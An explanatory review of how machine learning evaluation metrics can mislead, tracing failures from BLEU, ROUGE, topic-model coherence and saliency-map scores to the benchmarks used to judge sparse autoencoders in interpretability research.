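The first speech recognition contest, in 1987, compared a program that used rules written by people at Carnegie Mellon University with one from the company BBN that used a statistical model learned from data. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly, then decisively in a larger contest the next year. The contests scored programs by counting correct words. This metric was crude because it ignored how much each word mattered, but it gave researchers a clear answer to a question that years of argument had left open.

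Other contests followed in machine translation, information retrieval and fingerprint recognition. According to Mark Liberman, a former head of linguistics at Bell Labs, error rates usually fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through small improvements, until they approach a limit set by the task and the data. This kind of progress depends on a shared metric, because nobody can build on a 1% improvement without a reliable way to detect it.

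Good benchmark results can also win over sceptics. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that many in machine learning looked down on neural networks until striking results on ImageNet began to change their minds. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers published their test data when, according to statistical theory, they should have locked it away. Even so, ImageNet's ranking of classifiers largely held up on new photographs.

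People can check a transcript against the recording and a label against the photograph. Many later metrics score outputs that can't be checked this way, such as summaries, generated faces and explanations of neural networks, so the success of benchmarks in speech and image recognition is limited evidence for trusting these later metrics.

Koch and Peterson also argue that AI research sacrificed efficiency, simplicity and explainability for accuracy. They analysed about 90,000 AI papers from 1993 to 2018 and found that work on neural networks grew very rapidly from 2013, while work on other approaches stagnated. Older papers often plotted a method's accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone largely replaced these plots.

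Better hardware and larger datasets also favoured neural networks, so benchmarks were only part of the cause. Koch and Peterson think it is impossible to say whether this narrow approach is better or worse at producing knowledge than open-ended research. But the loss of explainability is one reason interpretability researchers have so much work to do.

### What conference checklists leave out

Conferences could counter some of these pressures through the questions they ask authors. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested how far they do this. The researchers reviewed 257 papers on evaluation methods from 1981 to 2024, mostly about language processing, and identified 22 recurring concerns. Language models labelled each paper with the concerns it discussed, and the researchers checked all the labels by hand.

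They then compared these concerns with two checklists for authors, one from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and one from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The ACL checklist covers 8 of the 22 concerns and the NeurIPS checklist covers 6. Fourteen appear in neither, including whether a test measures the intended ability and whether a better score leads to better results in practice.

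The ACL checklist has an item for reporting each metric's settings, which addresses the problem Post found with BLEU, but it has no specific item on the problems Callison-Burch and colleagues found. An author could compare two systems by BLEU alone, report the settings and a significance test, and fully answer both checklists' items on those subjects.

Researchers' attention may have shifted in the same direction. Reproducibility, or whether others can repeat a result, came up in 1.7% of the reviewed papers up to 2021 and in 15.0% of those from 2022 to 2024. The share that discussed whether metrics predict practical usefulness fell from 8.5% to 2.5%. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the 2.5% is only two of 80 papers and the review didn't aim to find every relevant paper.

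### Six warning signs

The histories of translation, summarization and computer vision suggest six signs of a weak metric. Researchers could have found most of these signs years earlier from published papers or small experiments. No single sign proves that a metric is invalid. For example, ImageNet accuracy still ranked classifiers well after researchers had spent a decade trying to raise it. The signs come from known failures, so they may fit those cases better than new ones.

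1. **Researchers validated the metric once, on few systems.** The first tests of BLEU and ROUGE covered few systems, and the first test of FID covered only obvious damage to photographs. Researchers then used all three to compare kinds of system that those tests hadn't included.

2. **Developers optimise it directly.** This doesn't always do harm, and tuning translation systems on BLEU worked fairly well. But Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cut FID sharply without changing the generator at all.

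3. **Trivial baselines score well.** Copying an article's first three sentences earned a good ROUGE score, which was partly deserved. A null baseline is a stricter test, because it is deliberately uninformative, such as a method with random parts. The Inception Score failed a test of this kind when altered noise outscored the best generators.

4. **Rankings change with implementation details.** Graham reordered a set of summarization systems just by changing the version of ROUGE, and the choice of resizing routine could outweigh the usual gap in FID between leading generators.

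5. **The metric has a weak link to the end goal.** People use translations and other generated texts to get something done, but Reiter's review of BLEU found only one paper that compared whole systems' scores with success at a task, and the results were poor.

6. **Researchers use it for differences smaller than its noise.** Typical published gains in BLEU and ROUGE were too small to show reliably which system people would prefer. *Position* (2026) describes the same problem across machine learning, where retraining a model from a different random starting point can change its score by more than the gain a paper reports.

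## What went wrong with earlier measures of interpretability?

Several of these warning signs appeared in interpretability before researchers applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models. Topic models, saliency maps and probes each had popular scores, and later tests showed that a good score meant less than researchers had assumed.

### Topic models and word intrusion

A topic model searches a large collection of documents for recurring themes. It represents each topic as a set of word probabilities and each document as a mixture of topics. Nobody labels the topics in advance, so users read a topic's most probable words, such as "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting", and decide what the topic is about, much as people now interpret an SAE latent from the texts that activate it.

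Researchers often compared topic models by held-out likelihood. They trained a model on most of the documents and calculated the probability it gave to the words in the rest. This measures how well the model predicts words, and a model can do that well with topics that nobody understands.

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested the topics on people. In its word-intrusion test, a person sees six words in random order. Five are a topic's most probable words, and the sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people can pick "apple" out of "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, and guessing would score about one in six. For one topic, seven of eight people chose "taxis" from a list that included "committee", "legislation" and "republican". But "taxis" was one of the topic's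 own top words, so the topic scored badly.

Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics. The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, usually had the best likelihood, but its topics did worst when people evaluated them. Across all the models, those with higher likelihood tended to have lower word-intrusion scores.

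This trend is based on only nine models per collection, and their likelihoods were similar. Word intrusion may also have been unfair to the correlated topic model, because an intruder from a related topic is harder to spot. But that model also did badly on a second test, in which people looked for the topic that didn't fit a document.

### Automatic coherence scores

Word intrusion requires people, so researchers looked for an automatic substitute. The usual choice became normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a reference collection such as Wikipedia. For two words w and v,

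NPMI = log( P(w, v) / (P(w) · P(v)) ) / (−log P(w, v))

where P(w) is the share of short passages that contain w, and P(w, v) is the share that contain both words. Suppose each word occurs in 1% of passages. If the words are unrelated, they occur together in 0.01% of passages, and NPMI is 0. If they occur together in 0.1%, NPMI is 0.33, and if they always occur together, it is 1. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

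NPMI, an automated score of topic coherence, became standard because Lau and colleagues found in 2014 that it correlated with human judgments, according to *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021). That test used older topic models. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers presenting the neural models that came later. All forty claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had people evaluate the topics. About three quarters didn't state which reference collection they had used, although this choice affects how well the score matches human judgment.

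To check NPMI on newer models, Hoyle and colleagues compared two neural models with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a classical model from 2003. At least 15 people judged each topic. D-VAE, one of the neural models, clearly scored highest on NPMI. In the human judgments, it did better than LDA on word intrusion but got worse ratings. In repeated comparisons of random sets of topics, between 31% and 48% of the significant differences in NPMI did not appear in people's judgments.

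NPMI, which scores a topic by how often its words occur together, favoured obscure topics. One D-VAE topic began "inc 6mo earns otc rev qtr", shorthand from financial reports. These terms constantly appear together, so the topic scored 0.56, but people gave it an average rating of only 1.6 out of 3. A topic about city government scored 0.09, although everyone found its intruder, the added word that didn't belong. Word intrusion has faults too. Only 23% of people found the intruder in a topic with words such as "bedroom", "taxes" and "broker", although the topic makes sense to anyone who knows the newspaper's property listings.

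Researchers first tested likelihood against people's understanding six years after LDA was published, and they tested NPMI on neural models seven years after validating it. The first test did change practice, since only three of the forty papers relied on a likelihood-based score without a coherence score. But researchers had replaced one automatic score with another and stopped asking people, so they were slow to notice when the new score stopped matching human judgment.

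### Deletion and insertion scores

The simplest kind of saliency map shows the gradient, or how much an image classifier's score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Researchers invented many other kinds and needed a way to choose between them. A common one is the deletion score:

1. Rank the pixels by their importance on the map.
2. Replace the most important ones with an uninformative value, such as the average colour.
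3. Record how far the probability of the predicted class has fallen, then continue with the next pixels.
4. Average the falls over the steps, and then over many images.

If f(x₀) is the probability for the original image and f(xₖ) the probability after k of L steps, one common version for a single image is

score = [ (f(x₀) − f(x₁)) + … + (f(x₀) − f(x_L)) ] / (L + 1)

Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 over three steps. The score is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 4, or 0.375. If another map leads to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, its score is 0.25, because it ranked the important pixels lower. An insertion score reverses the procedure by starting with a blank or blurred image and restoring the most important pixels first. A good map then makes the probability rise quickly.

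Deleting pixels leaves a photograph full of grey holes, unlike anything the classifier was trained on. The probability it assigns to the label may fall because the image is strange, even if the deleted pixels didn't matter. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar holes.

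### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built a metric, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), around this result. They computed a saliency map for every training and test image, replaced the pixels it ranked most important with the average colour, and trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered images. If those pixels matter, the new classifier should do badly. They repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed. They also included two null baselines, random pixels and an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use the classifier.

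These are the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy is better for the method.

| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Random pixels | 63.5% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, with gradients | 11.1% |

With retraining, three widely used methods did worse than choosing pixels at random, although all three had seemed to work without it. SmoothGrad-Squared, which adds noise to copies of the image and averages their squared gradients, did far better than any other method in the table.

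ROAR evaluates a map by training a new classifier, which may rely on different pixels from the classifier the map explains. It can also miss important pixels when the image contains the same information twice. If a classifier recognises a bird by its head, a correct map marks the head, but after the head is removed, a new classifier can learn to use the wings. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both limits and argued that testing several levels of removal would reveal redundancy.

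Rong and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the shape of the removed area can leak information. If a map marks a bird's outline, for example, the grey pixels still show its shape. This could partly explain why edge detection and gradients did worse than random pixels.

The shape of the removed region can also inflate a map's score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing 90% of each image in a set of bird photographs without using the classifier. A retrained classifier was still 62% accurate after they removed scattered random pixels, but only 5% accurate after they removed one random rectangle. ROAR rates an explanation higher when accuracy falls further, so it would rate the rectangle as an excellent explanation even though its position was random.

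Blurring a saliency map makes the marked areas more compact but can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues also prove that a map with no information about the classifier can beat an informative one. In their example, each image has two pixels, and only the first determines the label. One map marks whichever pixel the model treats as important. Another always marks the first pixel, so it reveals nothing about the model, but it gets the better score because ROAR then always removes the pixel that determines the label.

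An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), had reported the same effect when smoothing raised its own maps to the level of the best competitors. SmoothGrad-Squared may have benefited too, since Hooker and colleagues observed that it tended to remove whole objects. ROAR therefore gives good evidence against deletion without retraining, but weaker evidence about which saliency method is best.

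### Maps of randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They had reason to doubt it, because an edge detector produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so its saliency maps should change. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the activations of a late layer, did change. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back to the pixels, showed no change even when the whole network was random. Guided Backprop's users had been mistaking something close to edge detection for an explanation.

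In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so a network could only memorise them. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

Integrated gradients gave a less clear result, because whether it passed depended on how the researchers compared the maps from before and after randomisation. The method multiplies gradients by the image, so the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were random. The maps were still similar if the comparison ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. If the comparison included this sign, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately.

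*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) reports that several groups later found other factors that distort the weight test. For instance, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. A map could then change just because it is noisier. An unchanged map might also be correct. If an image shows a white digit on a black background, even a network trained on shuffled labels has to use the digit's pixels.

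Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a method works, since a meaningless scramble of the weights would pass the first one. Adebayo and colleagues intended the tests to rule methods out. Failing a test is more informative, at least when a map doesn't change at all.

Guided Backprop had been in use for about four years by then. A response, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), appeared within a year. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists randomisation among the standard evaluation methods and notes that the attribution methods that failed had done well on other metrics. Researchers have since applied the same idea to SAEs by using random baselines.

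### Are the saliency scores themselves reliable?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the scores used to evaluate saliency maps, rather than the maps themselves. They applied deletion scores to four saliency methods and an edge detector, using one small classifier and 10,000 images. The gradient multiplied by the image ranked first when they replaced deleted pixels with the average colour, but another method, SHAP, ranked first when they used random colours.

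They also deleted the least important pixels first, in which case a good map should make the probability fall slowly. This reversed the ranking, and the edge detector came out best, even though it doesn't use the classifier that the maps are supposed to explain. One reason is that edge detectors give low importance to large areas of even colour, which can be replaced without much effect on the classifier.

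The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured how well they agreed using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than chance would predict. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. An average over thousands of images can still be stable, just as translation metrics rank systems better than they score sentences. But a user can't rely on that average to choose a map for a particular image, and here even the average ranking depended on the replacement colour. The study tested only one classifier, so it shows that deletion scores can be unreliable but not how often they are.

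Hedström and colleagues extended this kind of testing to ten scores with a framework called MetaQuantus. Nobody knows the true explanation of a network's decision, so they couldn't test validity directly. Instead, they checked whether each score barely changed after a tiny disturbance to the image or the weights, and changed a lot after one large enough to alter the network's prediction. MetaQuantus combines the results into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. On ImageNet, the ten scores received values between 0.48 and 0.70.

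Pixel-Flipping, a deletion score, ranked highest even though deletion creates images unlike those the model was trained on. MetaQuantus can't detect this problem, because a score can resist small disturbances and respond to large ones even if it measures the wrong thing.

Since 2018, researchers have changed how they evaluate methods mostly by adding tests. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of the reliability checks that Tomsett and colleagues used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the weights of a new kind of image classifier and reports how far its saliency maps change. ROAR also remains in use, and Song and colleagues cite research from 2025 that uses it in the 2026 version of their paper. They recommend reporting how fragmented each map is alongside its ROAR score, so that readers can see when compact shapes may explain a good result,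 but they don't ask researchers to abandon ROAR. They also tested a revised form of ROAR designed to reduce such distortions, and blurring improved its scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Probes and control tasks

Barez and colleagues describe how research with probes (small classifiers trained on a network's activations) flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of the information activations contain. The usual evidence was the probe's accuracy, which can mislead in two ways.

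First, the probe may have learned the task by itself. If the activations only identify the word "dog", a flexible probe with enough training examples can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun. It will then predict nouns accurately even if the network doesn't represent nouns as a category.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be in category 17 and "table" in category 4. The labels follow no rule of language, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

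With invented numbers, two probes might compare like this:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Flexible | 91% | 86% | 5 points |

The flexible probe is more accurate, but it is nearly as good at memorising arbitrary labels, so its 91% is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, a language model of the time, had low selectivity. The choice of measure also affected conclusions about ELMo itself. Probes on its first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

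The other problem is that a network may not use the information a probe finds. For example, the activations of a network that judges film reviews may reveal each review's length, even if length doesn't affect the network's verdict. Even a highly selective probe could find this information. To learn whether the network uses length, researchers have to remove that information from the activations and see whether the verdict changes. But removing it can produce activations that never occur in normal use, much as deleting pixels produces unfamiliar images.

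Control tasks were introduced about four years after the earliest probing paper that Barez and colleagues cite. Their 2026 survey has separate sections on control tasks, probe complexity, and causal tests of whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Researchers now receive advice to run these checks, but that doesn't show how many papers follow it.

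## Do the standard scores for sparse autoencoders show that real features were found?

Unlike a probe, which looks for a property researchers chose in advance, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to find a model's features without labels. Nobody has a list of the true features to check its latents against, so researchers began by judging SAEs on the two quantities in their training objective: how few latents they use for each input and how accurately they reconstruct the model's activations.

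### Sparsity and reconstruction

L0 is the average number of latents that are active on one token (a word or piece of a word). An SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, but researchers usually aim for an L0 between 20 and 200. To measure reconstruction, they often use explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − m‖²)

Here x is an activation vector, x̂ its reconstruction and m the average activation vector. An SAE that reconstructs every activation exactly scores 1, and one that always outputs m scores 0.

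Recovered loss tests whether the language model still works when it has to use the reconstruction. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Researchers measure the normal loss H, the loss H* with the reconstruction in place of the activations, and the loss H₀ with the activations set to zero (zero ablation). Then

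recovered loss = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

The result depends heavily on H₀. As an invented example, suppose the normal loss is 3.0, and two SAEs raise it to 3.2 and 3.5. H₀ is 13 if the activations are set to zero, but 5 if they are replaced with their average.

| | Loss | Recovered, zero baseline | Recovered, average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 3.2 | 98% | 90% |
| SAE B | 3.5 | 95% | 75% |

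With SAE B, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 39%, since e^(−0.5) is 0.61. Yet B recovers 95% of the loss by the usual formula. Zeroing the activations gives the later layers an input unlike anything from training, much as deleting pixels does to an image classifier, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The choice of baseline can't change which of two SAEs scores higher on the same layer, but here it shrinks the gap from 15 points to 3. It can also change the ranking of SAEs trained on different layers or models.

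Researchers who proposed a new kind of SAE usually plotted reconstruction against L0 and counted better reconstruction at the same L0 as progress. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses an extreme case to show what this comparison can miss. An SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate latent to every possible activation vector. It would have an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction, but its latents would explain nothing.

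Real SAEs have a milder form of this problem, called feature absorption. Suppose one latent is active on words that start with S and another on the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but the SAE can lower its L0 if the "snake" latent also represents the first letter. The S latent is then active on most S words but not on a few, for no reason a user could guess. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs also mix correlated features when their L0 is too low or too high, and most SAEs in use have an L0 that is too low.

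### SAEBench

Announcing SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that the core challenge was not knowing how to measure how good an SAE is. They built a suite of tests closer to what people want from SAEs and ran it on more than 200 of them. Besides reconstruction, the suite covers these abilities:

| Test | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Explanation score | A language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts do |
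| Sparse probing | A probe predicts a concept, such as whether a text is in French, from only the k most relevant latents |
| Absorption | The test looks for words on which a first-letter latent fails and other latents take over |
| Unlearning | Researchers suppress latents linked to biology and check that the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest |
| RAVEL | Researchers copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model now puts Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French |
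| SCR | Researchers remove latents to correct a biased probe |
| TPP | Researchers remove latents to damage one probe without damaging others |

SCR stands for spurious correlation removal. Suppose researchers train a probe to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. The probe will partly rely on gender. They then ablate the N latents most strongly associated with gender and test the probe on balanced data. Suppose the biased probe was 70% accurate and an unbiased one is 95% accurate, a gap of 25 points. If the ablation raises the biased probe to 80%, it closes 10 of those points, so the score is 10/25, or 0.4.

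Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several professions. Researchers ablate the N latents that most affect one probe, then measure how much each probe's accuracy falls. The score is the fall in the target probe's accuracy minus the average fall in the others'. If the target probe's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points and the others' by an average of 4, the score is 0.16.

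Matryoshka SAEs showed why reconstruction wasn't enough. They have nested sets of latents, trained so that a small set has to reconstruct the activations by itself before the larger ones add detail. They reconstructed slightly worse than some rivals but did best on most of the tests, including sparse probing, absorption and SCR.

This is evidence against relying on reconstruction only if the other tests are valid, and Karvonen and colleagues had reasons to be cautious about them. Very different SAEs got similar scores on sparse probing. Matryoshka SAEs did better on SCR with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, but not with the even smaller Pythia-160M. Several tests cover only concepts with labelled data, so they examine a small fraction of each SAE's latents.

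### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested reconstruction on artificial data with known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and made each activation vector a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct settings for this data, 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

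Besides Matryoshka, the four included TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for every input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold below which each latent stays off.

In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. The other three SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for instance, matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, and perpendicular directions have 0). The three SAEs had learned different directions that reconstructed the data fairly well.

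In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them very common. The feature frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose help explain this. By their formula, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without learning the rare features, which may be the ones a researcher is looking for.

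These artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on data with a more realistic structure, and TopK again came closest to the true features. But its advantage may not extend to language models, where TopK SAEs did no better than the other kinds in the second half of the study.

### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues couldn't count recovered features, so they compared normal SAEs with ones that had been prevented from learning properly. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. They made three baselines:

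- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what activates each latent, and training adjusts only the thresholds and directions.

These results are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. "Editing" refers to the RAVEL test.

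| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The best baseline nearly matched the trained SAE on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90) and one-latent probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly beat it on editing (0.73 against 0.72). Guessing would score 0.50 on probing, so an SAE with random directions achieved almost nine tenths of the trained SAE's improvement over chance. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will match any given concept by luck.

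But these comparisons take the best of three baselines for each score, and no single baseline did well on every score. The soft-frozen SAE, which matched the trained one on explanations and editing, was far behind on five-latent probing. Across two models, three layers and two kinds of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and editing. The other 19 are weak evidence of equality, because three training runs per SAE are enough to detect only fairly large differences.

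RAVEL's editing score averages two numbers, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines came close to them there mainly because the trained SAEs did little better than making no edit.

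### Is a nearly frozen SAE a fair null baseline?

A null baseline has to be uninformative, and a soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A latent that starts at a random direction r can move to

w = 0.8 · r + 0.6 · f

where f is any direction at right angles to r. This keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with r and has a similarity of 0.6 with f, about thirty times what chance would give. If f is a true feature, the latent has learned a lot about it.

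Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed distance of any latent's starting point is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out exact matches but not partial ones like the one above. Their stricter version is better evidence, because it shows that the editing and one-latent probing scores depended little on how far the directions had moved. When they required a similarity of 0.95 to the starting point, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with a new direction, editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and one-latent probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

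Freezing the decoder is the wrong test for probing and explanation scores, because neither score uses the decoder's directions. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling a trained SAE's directions among its latents. Its sparse probing score stayed at 0.86 and its explanation score at 0.79, while its editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. So a good probing score from an SAE with a frozen decoder shows only that the encoder learned something and that these tests would not detect a wrong decoder.

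The frozen encoder is a fairer null baseline for these two scores, and trained SAEs were clearly better than it. Only about 30% of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7, when guessing would give 0.5. Chanin went further and made an SAE whose weights were all random, with a threshold that gave it the same L0 as the trained one:

| | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Explanation | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
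|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The random SAE scored lower on all six metrics. (sae-probes is a larger version of sparse probing.) However, a reader who saw only the random SAE's probing score of 0.74 might think it was a weak but useful SAE.

A result from medicine also suggests that trained latents capture more than random directions do. *SAE-Audit* (2026) looked for the latent that best identified each of many attributes of clinical trials. These latents had an average F1 score of 0.40, compared with 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for the model's own neurons. Yet a probe on the SAE was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than one on random directions at predicting whether a trial would be completed, a difference that could be due to chance. A probe can combine many poor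 directions into a good prediction, so its accuracy may reveal little about the individual latents.

Another kind of null test randomises the language model instead of the SAE, as Adebayo and colleagues did with image classifiers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on randomised models often get reconstruction and explanation scores similar to those from trained models. A random network still preserves some information about its input words, so its SAE may find real but trivial features. A user therefore can't determine from these scores whether the model learned a feature.

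The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version concludes only that current metrics are not enough to show that they do. The evidence supports the revised conclusion much better, because trained SAEs usually beat the baselines, but by less than most readers of the scores would have expected.

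### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

Null baselines test whether a score can distinguish a good SAE from a useless one, but researchers mostly use SAEBench to choose between two good ones. In May 2026, Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, tested whether six of its scores suit that purpose. He ran each score five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, compared three of them with the ground truth on artificial data, and tracked all six during SAE training.

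| Score | Variation between runs | Correlation with true quality | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.2% | Not tested | Rises |
| Sparse probing | 0.3–1.2% | 0.48 to 0.87 | Rises |
| RAVEL | 0.2% | Not testable | Rises |
| Explanation score | 0.5% | Not testable | Rises |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 4.4% | 0.65 | Falls for two of four SAEs |
| SCR, 500 removed | 6.2% | −0.64 | Falls |
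| TPP, 10 removed | 39% | −0.03 | Rises |
| TPP, 500 removed | 2.8% | 0.60 | Falls |

The variation is the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the average score. TPP is usually measured with ten latents removed. In that setting it averaged only 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.010, so a comparison based on one run of each SAE is mostly noise.

The artificial data came from SynthSAEBench, a model with 16,384 known features. Some form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can occur only with a more general one. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five kinds, each with 4,096 latents, on this data and measured how closely their directions matched the true features. He also built a perfect SAE by copying 4,096 of the true features into it. At its usual setting, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

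Chanin doesn't establish the cause, but part of it may be that the test removes a fixed number of latents. A perfect SAE represents an unwanted feature with only one or two latents. The test removes ten anyway, so the other eight or nine can only be irrelevant or useful. Removing 500 should do much more damage, and at that setting better SAEs did tend to score lower. SCR also depended on details that few users would think about, such as the batch size used to train its probe. Raising it from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with true quality from 0.79 to 0.54.

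TPP had a different fault. As a control, Chanin ran it on features too rare for the SAEs to have latents for. A valid score for these features shouldn't depend on the SAE's quality, but TPP correlated more strongly with true quality on them (0.42) than on features the SAEs could represent (−0.03). He suspects that TPP partly measures how an SAE mixes features together.

The results during training are easier to interpret, because an SAE should improve as it trains. When the tests removed 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores fell over training for all four SAEs. By these scores, the SAEs would be better with less training or none. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both metrics.

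Karvonen and colleagues had singled out SCR a year earlier because it showed clear and substantial differences between kinds of SAE. Those differences were one reason to think Matryoshka SAEs were better, though these SAEs also did well on sparse probing and absorption. Clear differences in a score don't guarantee that it ranks the methods correctly.

### Why sae-probes did best

The most reliable test was sae-probes, which researchers added to SAEBench after its publication. It measures the same thing as ordinary sparse probing but uses 113 datasets instead of 5, so the quirks of any one dataset matter less. It also uses held-out data to set how strongly each probe is restrained from overfitting, which makes the score less dependent on arbitrary training settings. When Chanin compared four quite different SAEs, the differences in their sae-probes scores were five to seven times as large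 as the random fluctuation during training, compared with only 1.8 times for explanation scores.

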